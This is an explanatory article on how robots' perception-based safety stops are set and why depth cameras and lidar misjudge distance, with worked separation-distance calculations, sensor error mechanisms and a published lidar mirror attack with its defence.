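# Reliability of Perception-Based Safety Stops in Robots and Embodied AI Agents

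## What a safety stop is and how its trigger distance is set

A safety stop halts a robot to prevent harm when something is, or seems to be, too close to it. In factories, a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane around the machine often triggers the stop. Newer robots may instead use a depth camera, or a neural network that estimates distance from ordinary images. In every case, a sensor and software produce a distance, and a controller compares it with a limit.

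For example, a wheeled robot might be crossing a cluttered storeroom at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace, with a metal shelf four metres straight ahead. Its depth camera returns a distance of 1.7 metres for part of the shelf. The controller halts the robot for anything nearer than 1.9 metres, so the robot stops with more than three metres of clear floor in front of it. Nobody was in danger. The brakes worked and the controller compared the reading with the threshold correctly, but the camera's reading was 2.3 metres too short.

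The robot in this scene is an embodied agent, an AI system that senses and acts through a real or simulated body, such as a robot arm, wheeled robot, quadruped or humanoid. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail and how engineers can govern them, uses "embodied AI" in much the same sense and includes self-driving vehicles. The camera produces a depth map, an image in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Some robots have no depth sensor and rely on predicted depth, which a neural network estimates from colour images. The 1.9-metre limit is the trigger distance, the measured distance below which the controller orders the stop. The component that compares the measured distance with this limit is part of the safety layer, which can halt or alter motion independently of the system that plans the task.

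The robot made a false stop, which is a safety stop when nothing is close enough to require one. A missed stop is a failure to stop, or to stop in time, when something is close enough to require it. Underestimating the range to an object tends to cause false stops, while overestimating it tends to cause missed stops.

Suppose the camera adds a metre to every distance, and a person walks towards the robot. The reading falls to the trigger distance of 1.9 metres only when the person is 0.9 metres away. The robot then brakes too late to avoid a collision if the person keeps walking. An error affects whether the robot stops only if it puts the reading on the wrong side of the trigger distance. Misreading a shelf at four metres as six, or a person at one metre as 0.8, makes no difference.

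A robot can also make a task stop, which is a halt the agent chooses because it believes it has reached its goal. Suppose someone tells the storeroom robot to drive to the shelf and wait there, and the agent takes the 1.7-metre reading as proof of arrival and ends its run. To a bystander, this looks the same as a safety stop, and the same bad pixels can cause both. But a task stop is not a safety function. If the robot misses a task stop, it overshoots, but the safety layer should still prevent a collision. There may be no such backup if a safety stop fails. A tester who records only that "the robot stopped" therefore confuses a navigation result with a safety result.

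### From the sensor to the brakes

The sensor collects light, and software converts the signal into distances. The software discards the pixels that belong to the floor or the robot's own body, then finds the smallest remaining distance in the region the robot monitors. If that distance is below the trigger distance, the controller sends a stop command to the motor drives, and the robot begins to slow. Because the simplest version of this test uses only the smallest distance, one patch of bad pixels can stop the robot. Some designers add a persistence filter, which orders a stop only if an obstacle appears in several frames or several neighbouring pixels.

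The robot and the person keep moving during each step. Yang and colleagues divide the reaction time into sensing, perception, model inference, communication and actuation. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves toward them at 1.0 m/s, the gap closes at 2.6 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time uses up 0.26 metres. A slow neural network therefore makes the robot less safe, however accurate the network is, unless the designer increases the trigger distance.

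The sensor alone can account for a good part of the delay before a safety stop. In *Evaluation of On-Robot Depth Sensors for Industrial Robotics* (2023), Adamides, Avery and colleagues mounted three depth sensors on a robot arm to test whether they suited safety monitoring. They ran a stereo camera at 60 frames per second and a spinning lidar at 20. They ran a time-of-flight camera, which measures how long light takes to return, at 15 because it dropped frames inconsistently at 30, which they judged unacceptable for safety-critical use. At 15 frames per second, a new depth map arrives every 67 milliseconds. A person who steps into view just after one frame goes undetected until the next, and in that time the gap between person and robot shrinks by about 0.17 metres. At 60 frames per second, it shrinks by about 0.04 metres.

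How the robot slows down is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of the company's arms:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the robot to rest under control, using motor power to brake, and removes the power once the robot is still.
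- Category 2 also brings the robot to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop needs no working motor control, but the machine can coast before it halts. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial drives and controls, describes it as an uncontrolled stop and, in its *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of the machine's working zone until the coasting ends. Category 0 is even worse for a humanoid robot, which falls over if it loses power in mid-stride.

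A robot that stops because a person has come too close usually keeps its power on. Adamides and colleagues describe a "safety-rated monitored stop", in which the robot stays powered but disabled and can resume without the complete restart that an emergency stop requires. This is how a category 2 stop works, with a safety function checking that the robot stays still. It suits a robot that is likely to stop often. If the storeroom robot had made an emergency stop for its phantom obstacle, someone would have had to walk over and restart it.

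### The separation formula

The 1.9-metre trigger distance in the storeroom comes from a calculation that engineers use for speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops so that it never reaches a person while moving. ISO set out the calculation in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main industrial robot standard at the time, listed speed and separation monitoring among four methods of collaboration but gave no details for implementing any of them.

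The 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), takes in most of the specification's requirements and devotes a mandatory annex, Annex L, to the separation distance. In the form that Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce from ISO/TS 15066, the required distance is:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

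The table defines each term and gives its value for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². At that rate, the robot takes 0.5 seconds to brake to a stop. The numbers come from an illustration by Yang and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m |
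| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 m |
| C | Distance a body part can intrude into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.33 m, together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person | included above |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the measured position of the robot | included above |

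The first three terms add up to 1.57 metres. The allowances bring the total to 1.90.

Most of the required distance, 1.12 of the 1.57 metres, covers how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. Weaker braking therefore adds more to the required distance than the robot's own extra travel. If a heavy load or a slippery floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², braking takes one second, and the required distance before allowances rises from 1.57 to 2.62 metres. The robot's longer braking distance accounts for 0.25 metres of that increase, and the person's extra walking accounts for the other 0.80.

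A second standard, ISO 13855, covers how far a light curtain, scanner or similar safeguard should be from a dangerous machine. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the approach speed, T is the overall response time including braking, D_DS is an allowance for reaching, and Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty and brake fade. When the hazard itself moves, a further term is added for its travel. For the storeroom robot, K × T is 1.12 metres and the robot's travel is 0.45 metres, which again add up to 1.57 metres.

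Pilz adds a useful practical detail: an engineer who measures the response time takes the worst of ten measurements, not the average.

ISO published a new edition of ISO 13855 in November 2024, but the new robot standard, ISO 10218-2, published three months later, still cites the 2010 edition. Under the usual rule for dated references, only the cited edition applies. The 2024 edition added a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown.

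The allowances need as much care as the motion terms because they account for sensor quality. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the allowance as C = 8(d − 14), in millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 30 mm object needs 128 mm of extra distance, because a hand can reach farther through a coarser grid before a beam detects it.

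The error in the robot's position is much smaller than the error in the person's, because robots measure their own joints very well. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts the robot's error at typically 0.1 mm, small enough to neglect. It attributes the error in the person's position to imperfect alignment of scans, the coarseness of the grid that stores them and low scanner resolution.

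Z_d enlarges the trigger distance so that the robot still stops in time when the sensor overestimates a person's distance, provided the error stays within the allowance. It does not protect against underestimates. If anything, it makes the false stops they cause more likely, because more wrong readings fall within a larger trigger distance.

The designer chooses the formula's inputs, and they greatly affect the required distance. Yang and colleagues' figures describe a fairly quick robot among people who walk freely. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the same terms to an arm in a small workspace, with a human speed of 0.8 m/s, a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. It sets C at 0.08 metres and each position error at 0.02 metres. If the arm brakes evenly, the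 required distance is about 0.35 metres, less than a fifth of the storeroom figure. Doubling the human speed to the usual 1.6 m/s raises it to about 0.53 metres. The lower speed may well be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but it is half the usual walking speed, so the workspace has to prevent people from moving faster.

### When every obstacle counts as a person

For a fixed obstacle such as a shelf, S_h is zero, and the robot needs only the distance it covers itself, which is 0.20 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking, or 0.45 metres before allowances. The following table shows how the two figures change with robot speed if reaction time and deceleration stay the same.

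| Robot speed | Person approaching at 1.6 m/s | Fixed obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.59 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.16 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.57 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.38 m | 0.86 m |

A laser scanner or depth camera measures the distance to an object but does not identify it. If the system cannot tell whether an object 1.2 metres away is a carton or a crouching person, the designer has to assume it is a person. The shorter trigger distance that would be adequate for a carton would be dangerous for a person, and an average of the two distances would still be unsafe.

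The larger trigger distance also makes the storeroom robot far more sensitive to depth errors. At 1.9 metres, the robot stops falsely if the camera underestimates the distance to the shelf by a little over half. At 0.45 metres, the camera would have to underestimate it by nearly nine-tenths. A robot that treats furniture as people therefore stops too early for nearby furniture, and smaller depth errors can make it stop for furniture that is far away.

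Suppose, for example, that a robot 0.6 metres wide drives down the middle of an aisle 1.5 metres wide, leaving 0.45 metres between each side and the shelves. The robot is not moving towards the shelves, so the required sideways distance for them is only the position error. But a person at the side could walk into the robot during the 0.7 seconds it takes to halt, so the human term still requires 1.12 metres. If the designer applies that distance all round, both shelves lie inside the protected area and the robot never sets off.

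Slowing down reduces the required clearance only so far, because it shortens the robot's braking time but not its reaction time. Even when the robot is barely moving and its braking time is close to zero, a person covers 0.32 metres during the 0.2-second reaction time. With the 0.33 metres of allowances, the robot still needs 0.65 metres on each side, more than the 0.45 metres available in the aisle.

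Designers can make the protected area long in front and narrow at the sides so that the robot can get down an aisle. This assumes that nobody will step out from between the shelves, which may be reasonable if the shelves are solid and closed at the back. The assumption is less reasonable in a room full of chairs and half-stacked cartons, and the robot has no independent way to check it.

When space is limited, a designer can solve the formula for speed. Yang and colleagues describe a workstation with at most 1.5 metres between robot and worker, less than the 1.90 metres they require. The options they list are a slower robot, better brakes, repositioned sensors, a smaller shared space or a physical barrier. With their other figures unchanged, the robot would have to slow from 1.0 to about 0.72 m/s, which is tolerable for one workstation. If only one metre is available, the limit falls to about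 0.32 m/s, and a delivery robot working among furniture would take three times as long to make each trip.

Many systems slow the robot gradually before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an inner protective field surrounded by a warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and halts when the person reaches the protective field. If the inner boundary is at 1.9 metres and the outer at 3.0, a person at 2.45 metres halves the speed. This reduces abrupt halts, but in a crowded room something is almost always inside the warning field. The robot can then run slowly for long periods without recording a stop, so a count of false stops doesn't include the lost speed.

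The more ambitious remedy is to tell people and objects apart. Himmelsbach and colleagues studied the problem in a factory, where driverless carts pass close to a robot arm and the arm slows for each cart as it would for a human. They multiply S_h by a factor that is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, and they estimate that this can cut the required distance by more than half. The reduction in the storeroom example, from 1.57 to 0.45 metres, is consistent with that estimate at 71 per cent. They set the factor using a small thermal camera, and the system treats anything in view warmer than 24 °C as human.

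According to the paper, a cart with a hot motor would be mistaken for a person, which wastes time but harms nobody. Mistaking a person for a machine is dangerous, and the paper's measurements show how this could happen. A camera with a narrow 33-degree view detected a person at up to four metres, but one with a 90-degree view could not separate a person from the background beyond about two metres, because each pixel blended the warmth of a face with the cooler room behind it. A system that relied on the wide camera would classify a person three metres away as a machine, drop the human term and let the robot continue.

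Classification can therefore shorten the trigger distance only as far as the classifier is reliable. The sensible default is to treat any unidentified object as a person, which in a cluttered room may include much of the furniture.

### What a fixed walking speed leaves out

The 1.6 m/s figure is a long-standing convention, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current ISO 13855, describes its approach speeds as tested by time and practice. It also excludes running, jumping and falling, notes that other kinds of approach may be faster or slower, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Those limits are reasonable in a factory that admits trained adults, but a robot in a home, a shop or a hospital corridor will meet running children. ISO's *Robotics* also excludes service robots to which the public has access, consumer products and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, so a designer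 who uses the formula for a household robot is borrowing it from a setting where people are less likely to run.

Someone running at 3 m/s covers 2.10 metres during the storeroom robot's 0.7-second halt, compared with 1.12 metres at the assumed walking speed. The required distance rises to 2.55 metres before allowances, already 0.65 metres more than the 1.90-metre trigger distance. A designer could assume 3 m/s from the start, but the robot would then stop for people in even more of the room.

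ISO 13855 uses a speed of 2.0 m/s for reaching hands and arms. Pilz explains that if the distance calculated with this speed exceeds half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, as long as the result is still at least half a metre. The lower speed makes sense at longer distances because a person beyond arm's reach has to walk.

The harder problem is that a sensor may measure the wrong part of the person. *3D sensors* (Denenberg, 2019) describes a lidar that scans a single flat plane and detects something a few metres away. The object could be a pair of legs, and the person's arms could be much closer, so the robot has to stop. Even an accurate distance to the legs can therefore overestimate the distance to the person. A sensor that captures the whole body can let the robot keep working until an arm stretches towards it. Denenberg co-founded a company that was developing such a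 system, but the geometric argument doesn't depend on whose sensor is used.

Even a walking person does not move at constant speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) contrasts the classical calculation, in which a person approaches at a steady speed, with a controller that also accounts for the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest gap before the robot stops. Real movement is jerkier than either model assumes, so C, originally an allowance for a hand reaching past the sensor, also has to cover the remaining error. A designer who reduces C to get a robot through a doorway may therefore remove protection that the rest of the calculation relies on.

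The formula also makes fixed assumptions about the robot. A wheeled base on a dry floor brakes in much the same way each time, but a walking robot does not. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance software and on where it is in its stride when the stop command arrives. Its designers can bound the separation distance only by measuring the worst stopping time they can provoke. The humanoid may also be walking towards the person, so their speeds add, and the study limits the closing speed by restricting the robot's route and commanded speed.

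The calculated trigger distance is useful only if the sensor can detect a person at that distance, and clutter can prevent this whatever walking speed the calculation assumes. Someone who steps out from behind a stack of cartons one metre ahead is already well inside the 1.90 metres that the storeroom robot needs, so the stop comes too late even if the depth map is flawless. To stop in time, allowances included, the robot would have to pass the cartons at no more than about 0.32 m/s, whether or not anyone is there. If a hidden person could first appear at 0.65 metres or less, no speed is low enough, and the designer has to move the cartons, route the robot elsewhere or add a second sensor to cover the blind side.

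## Why sensors report far objects as near, and near objects as far

The storeroom robot stopped because its camera measured the distance to a shelf as 1.7 metres when it was 4.0. Ordinary measurement noise rarely causes an error that large. On a flat, well-lit wall a few metres away, a good depth camera is accurate to within several centimetres, which the allowances in the trigger distance can absorb. Errors of a metre or more usually occur because the software calculates the wrong distance from light that reached the sensor from real surfaces. How that happens, and whether the object appears too near or too far, depends on how the sensor measures distance.

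### Stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways between them. This shift, the disparity, is large for near points and small for far ones, as anyone can check by holding up a finger and closing each eye in turn. Rossi, Cioccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Outdoor Characterization and Geometry-Aware Error Modelling of an RGB-D Stereo Camera*, derive the distance from similar triangles:

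Z = fB / d

Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses in metres, and d the disparity in pixels. Differentiating this shows what a small disparity error, δd, does to the distance:

error ≈ Z² · δd / (fB)

Suppose the focal length is 640 pixels and the lenses are 5 cm apart, so that fB is 32 pixel-metres. A surface then has a disparity of 32 pixels at 1 metre and 8 pixels at 4 metres. If the measured disparity is off by a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 0.8 cm at 1 metre and about 12.5 cm at 4 metres, so quadrupling the distance makes the error about sixteen times as large.

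A small disparity error can make an object appear farther or nearer than it is, but the same size of error adds more distance than it removes. At 4 metres, a two-pixel error gives a reading of 5.33 metres if the disparity is too small and 3.20 metres if it is too large.

In the storeroom, the software must have matched the wrong points in the two images. To read 1.7 metres instead of 4.0, it would have to measure a disparity of about 19 pixels instead of 8, and no camera is noisy enough to cause an error that large.

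*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the conditions that cause wrong matches, including plain surfaces, repeated patterns and points visible to only one lens. According to *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025), every candidate match on a plain surface is equally poor, while a repeated pattern offers several good matches, only one of which is right. The repeated pattern is probably worse for a safety stop. Software can detect that a blank wall offers no good match and leave a hole in the depth map, but a wrong match on a repeated pattern looks as good as the right one.

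If a wire shelf is 4 metres away and its upright bars are 15 cm apart, the bars repeat every 24 pixels in the example camera's image. The correct disparity is 8 pixels, but 32 fits equally well because it lines each bar up with its neighbour. If the software picks 32, it calculates that the shelf is 1 metre away. With bars 7 cm apart, the first wrong match is at about 19 pixels, which gives a distance of 1.7 metres.

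The same mistake can also make a near object appear far away. If a person stands 1 metre from the camera in a shirt with vertical stripes just under 4 cm apart, the correct disparity is 32 pixels, but the stripes also allow a plausible wrong match at 8 pixels. That match would put the person at 4 metres, well outside the trigger distance.

Many stereo cameras project a pattern of infrared dots to give themselves features to match on plain surfaces. This works indoors, but sunlight can wash out the dots. Rossi and colleagues tested a RealSense D455, a stereo camera common in robotics, on a farm and found no significant difference between having the projector on and off.

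Their tests also show that light can change the direction of the error. The camera faced a grey panel, in the setting meant for accuracy and with the projector off. At 16 metres, the median reading was 15.0 metres at midday and 17.9 at sunset. At 4 metres, it was 3.99 at midday and 3.67 at sunset, but the sunset figure came from less than 1 per cent of the panel's pixels, as the rest returned no distance.

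Rossi and colleagues report larger errors towards the edge of the picture, but some of these may come from geometry rather than the sensor. A depth map normally stores distance along the camera's axis, not the straight-line distance to the object. A panel 4 metres away in a straight line and 35 degrees to one side should therefore read 3.28 metres, and the midday readings there were about 3.3. If a robot's software makes the same mistake and treats the stored value as the straight-line distance, everything 35 degrees off centre seems 18 per cent too near, even with a perfect camera.

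### How accurate current stereo cameras are

Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, tested four models in a long hallway. On a flat surface, every camera's average reading was within 2 cm of the true distance up to 1.75 metres. At 4 metres, the ZED 2 and the RealSense D455 were still within 3 cm on average, but the D455's individual readings were much more scattered, with a standard deviation of about 3 per cent, or 12 cm. Beyond 1 metre, the two RealSense models tended to overestimate distance.

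Average error is a poor predictor of false stops, because the simplest stopping rule depends on the single nearest pixel. When Rustler and colleagues replaced the flat surface with a plastic doll, the ZED 2 had the best average accuracy at 4 metres but also the most stray points. A few stray points in front of the doll matter more to a safety stop than an average error of 3 cm.

Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring*, tested three stereo cameras and one time-of-flight camera at 1 to 5 metres. At 5 metres, the average error ranged from about 1 cm to more than 1.4 metres, depending on the camera. The OAK-D Pro had the largest error, although Rustler and colleagues had measured its average error at about 7 cm at 4 metres. Distance may explain some of the gap, since the camera's error rose sharply beyond 3 metres,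 but a designer could not have predicted the 5-metre error from the earlier measurement. Camera type is no better guide, since the OAK-D Pro and the RealSense D456 both use stereo with a projected pattern, yet their results differed more than those of any other pair.

Test distance matters even at close range. In *Comparing Commercial Depth Sensor Accuracy for Medical Applications* (2026), a RealSense D405's mean error in measuring a piece of pork belly rose by two-thirds, from 3.3 mm at 33 cm to 5.5 mm at 50 cm.

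Most accuracy tests also use an easy target. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) argues that flat, richly textured panels make matching trivial and hide the large, sporadic errors that occur in real scenes. The paper promotes the products of NODAR, a stereo vision company with a reason to criticise the usual test. The criticism is still right, because a randomly textured panel has no repeated bars that a stereo system could mismatch.

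### Time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera lights the scene with infrared light that brightens and dims millions of times a second. As Tölgyessy, Dekan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect and Its Comparison to Kinect V1*, each pixel measures how far the returning light lags behind the emitted light within this cycle. The lag, or phase, gives the distance:

Z = (c / 2f) × (phase / 360°)

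Here c is the speed of light and f is the frequency at which the light brightens and dims, not the focal length. At 30 MHz, light travels 10 metres in one cycle, enough to reach a surface 5 metres away and return.

The phase shows how far through a cycle the returning light is, but not how many whole cycles have passed. If a camera's cycle covers 5 metres, an object at 6 metres produces the same phase as one at 1 metre, and the camera reports 1 metre. This error is called phase wrapping. *Time of the Flight of the Gaussians* (2025) gives the greatest distance a camera can measure without ambiguity as c/2f, which is 5 to 10 metres for most real cameras. The camera reports any object beyond that distance as within it, so wrapping always makes far objects look near.

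A lower frequency extends the range but makes the measurement coarser. A one-degree phase error amounts to 1.4 cm at 30 MHz and 4.2 cm at 10 MHz. This is a reason to use high frequencies, but they wrap at shorter distances. At 65 MHz the range is only 2.3 metres, so a shelf at 4.0 metres reads as 1.7 metres. Wrapping alone could therefore have stopped the storeroom robot.

The usual remedy is a second frequency, and *Learnable Burst-Encodable Time-of-Flight Imaging for High-Fidelity Long-Distance Depth Sensing* (2025) cites work on it from as early as 2010. Suppose the camera measures at 30 MHz and then at 40 MHz, where the range is 3.75 metres. For an object at 6 metres, it obtains two wrapped readings:

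- At 30 MHz it reads 1 metre, which could mean 1, 6, 11 or 16 metres.
- At 40 MHz it reads 2.25 metres, which could mean 2.25, 6, 9.75 or 13.5 metres.

Only 6 metres is on both lists. The two frequencies together repeat every 15 metres, so an object at 16 metres would read as 1 metre, but few rooms are that long. Noise can still lead the software to the wrong pair. With these frequencies, the two distances in a wrong pair are always at least 1.25 metres apart, so the two readings have to disagree by more than about 0.6 metres before a wrong pair fits better than the right one. A dark, distant surface that returns very little light could cause a disagreement that large.

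A second check uses brightness. Returning light weakens with the square of the distance, so a wall at 6 metres returns 1/36 as much light as it would at 1 metre. Software can discard any pixel that is too faint for its apparent distance. But a black trouser leg at 1 metre may also be faint, and if the software discards it, the robot may fail to stop for a person. A reflective vest at 6 metres may be bright enough to pass the check as a near object and stop the robot unnecessarily.

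Light can also reach a pixel by more than one route, which causes an error called multipath interference. In the corner of a room, for example, some light bounces off one wall onto the other before it returns, and the pixel combines this longer route with the direct one. This normally makes the surface appear too far away, because every indirect route is longer than the direct one. But if an indirect route adds more than half the unambiguous range (half is 2.5 metres at 30 MHz), the phase shifts the other way and the surface appears too near.

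Software can correct much of this in controlled scenes. *Multipath Interference Suppression in Indirect Time-of-Flight Imaging* (2025) reports a mean error after correction of 3.8 mm in a wall corner and 3.7 mm on glass. The root-mean-square error in the corner, which gives more weight to large errors, was still 15 mm. This gap suggests a minority of pixels kept much larger errors.

Time-of-flight cameras measure the distance to simple targets accurately. Tölgyessy and colleagues moved a white plate with a robot arm and confirmed the manufacturer's figure for the Azure Kinect, an error below 11 mm at up to 3.5 metres. Dadashzadeh and colleagues tested another time-of-flight camera, the Orbbec Femto Bolt, and found an average error of 11 to 18 mm under normal lighting at every distance from 1 to 5 metres. Sunlight makes these cameras less reliable. Outdoors, Tölgyessy and colleagues found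 noise in the empty air around their plate, and about 0.3 per cent of measurements were false even within 1.5 metres. At that rate, each depth map of 100,000 pixels would contain about 300 false distances.

### Object edges

A pixel at the edge of an object covers part of the object and part of whatever is behind it. A time-of-flight camera blends the two signals and reports a distance where there is no surface. These false points are called flying pixels. When Tölgyessy and colleagues placed a plate 4 mm thick in front of a wall, flying pixels appeared outside the plate, around its edges.

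Stereo cameras have a similar problem because they match small windows of pixels rather than single pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial image pair in which every patch has a unique texture, so repeated patterns cannot interfere. The software recovered disparities of 5.03, 15.03 and 25.04 pixels inside the objects, against true values of 5, 15 and 25. It produced a band of speckle along the edges, because a window that covers two distances has no single correct disparity.

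Neural networks that estimate depth from stereo images still make many errors at object boundaries. In *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (2025), four learned stereo methods had error rates of 37 to 44 per cent at object boundaries in a standard set of indoor images. One of the newer methods had an error rate of 0.39 per cent on plain surfaces in a different set. Networks can apparently infer the depth of a plain surface from context much more easily than they can locate an object's exact edges.

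Clutter multiplies these errors because it multiplies edges. A bare wall has none, while a wire shelf with forty upright bars has eighty.

A blended distance usually lies between the two real ones, too far for the object in front and too near for the background. This error doesn't affect a controller that uses only the smallest distance in view, because the object in front is nearer still. But if the controller checks whether a particular space is free, false points behind a chair leg can make a gap appear blocked when the robot could safely drive through it.

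With a time-of-flight camera that uses one frequency, the blended reading can be nearer than both surfaces. Suppose a pixel at 30 MHz receives equal light from a chair leg at 2.0 metres and a wall at 4.9 metres. The two are more than half the unambiguous range apart, so the combined phase corresponds to a point beyond the wall and wraps round to 0.95 metres. The robot stops for a point about a metre in front of the chair, although neither surface is inside the 1.9-metre trigger distance. Measuring at a second frequency reveals most such points because the two readings differ. Software can also use the sharper outlines in an ordinary photograph to repair the edges, as in *Color-Guided Flying Pixel Correction in Depth Images* (2024).

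Published accuracy figures leave out most of these errors. According to *How the Processing Mode Influences Azure Kinect Body Tracking Results*, the manufacturer's error figure for the Azure Kinect does not include multipath interference. *Experimental Procedure for the Metrological Characterization of Time-of-Flight Cameras* reports an unusually thorough test of three cameras that showed both flying pixels and multipath errors but did not measure their size. A designer who sets Z_d (the allowance for error in a person's measured position) from a data sheet is therefore using the camera's accuracy on a flat plate.

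### Lidar

Most lidars send out short laser pulses and time their return. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a timing error of 15 nanoseconds would produce the storeroom's 2.3-metre error. Timing circuits are far more accurate than that, so large errors, as with cameras, come from light that took an unexpected route or came from an unexpected place.

Lidar has a problem similar to phase wrapping when an echo returns after the next pulse has left, because the lidar may match the echo to the wrong pulse. A lidar that fires every microsecond can measure up to 150 metres unambiguously, but an object at 160 metres could read as 10. Indoors, walls stop the beam well short of that range. Outdoor lidars can vary the interval between pulses so that a late echo appears at a different false distance each time, which makes it easy to reject.

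Reflective tape and safety signs reflect so much light that they can overload the detector. The strong signal may cross the detection threshold early, making the object appear slightly too near. It can also spill into neighbouring beams, which makes the object seem wider than it is. A strip of tape beside an aisle may then appear to extend into it.

Dust and steam reflect part of a lidar pulse before it reaches anything solid, so the lidar reports an obstacle in mid-air. Some lidars record several echoes from each pulse, and software can choose the last one, which usually comes from the solid surface behind the cloud. But when a beam partly hits a person's fingers and partly hits the wall behind them, the last echo comes from the wall, so the software misses the fingers. Thick steam is worse, because the lidar may receive no echo from a person on the other side.

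### Glass and mirrors

A lidar beam that hits a mirror bounces off at an angle. If the beam never returns, the lidar records empty space. If it hits another object and returns by the same route, the lidar places that object straight ahead, behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) gives the reported distance as the distance from the lidar to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the object. Windows, wet floors and glossy paint can have the same effect.

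A robot driving towards a mirror can overestimate its distance from it. At 1.2 metres from a mirrored wall, the robot may measure its own reflection at 2.4 metres. If it were set to stop at a measured distance of 1.9 metres, it would not stop until the wall was 0.95 metres away, and only if its beams struck the reflection squarely. A mirror to one side can instead cause a false stop by making an object appear in empty space that the robot is about to enter.

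Depth cameras have trouble with glass too. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows that ordinary depth sensors fail to measure windows, glass doors and tabletops accurately, so the correct distances had to be annotated afterwards. Rustler and colleagues found a transparent spray bottle among the hardest household objects to measure. They suspect that the measurements were as good as they were only because the table was visible through the bottle. With clear glass, a camera often measures the distance to whatever is behind it. The glass then seems farther away than it is, which is dangerous if the robot is heading for a glass door.

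Someone can also place mirrors on purpose. Yahia and colleagues did this with a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and could make phantom obstacles appear in the lidar data and real ones disappear from it. The phantoms passed through the vehicle's detection and planning software and caused false emergency braking. The attack didn't require access to the vehicle's software. The lidar worked normally, and every phantom point was a correct measurement of a real pulse.

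*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla et al., 2026) describes software that removes such phantoms before the rest of the system uses the data. The software looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors and examines whatever appears behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot have directly measured an object behind it. A phantom is also unusually dim because its light reflects off the mirror twice, losing strength each time. If the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, the phantom has ρ² of the brightness it would otherwise have. The software removes an object when these signs persist over several scans.

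On nine recordings of the real attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98.3 per cent of the points it removed were phantom. On average, fewer than four phantom points per scan remained. In simulated drives without the defence, the car stopped for a nonexistent obstacle every time, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind. With MirrorGuard running, the same attack caused no false stops or crashes.

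These results are strong evidence about false stops on roads but provide little about missed stops, because Bouferroum and colleagues left out mirrors that hide real objects. The software also holds back all readings from the direction of a suspected mirror for half a second or more while it decides whether an object is a phantom. If a person in that direction and the storeroom robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 1.3 metres in half a second. An indoor robot would have to add that distance to its trigger distance.

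### Distances predicted from a single image

When depth is predicted from an image, the image alone does not determine the scale. A scale model of a room at one-tenth the normal size, photographed from one-tenth of the distance, produces the same picture as the real room. A point's position in the image is fX/Z, where f is the camera's focal length, X is how far the point lies to the side, and Z is how far it lies ahead. Multiplying both X and Z by ten leaves that position unchanged.

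To estimate distance from an image, the network uses what it learned in training, such as the usual size of doors, chairs and people. It also needs the camera's focal length, because a distant object through a long lens can look the same as a near one through a short lens. Some models convert every image to a standard focal length, then convert the distances back. Others take the direction of each pixel's line of sight as an input, or estimate the focal length from the image.

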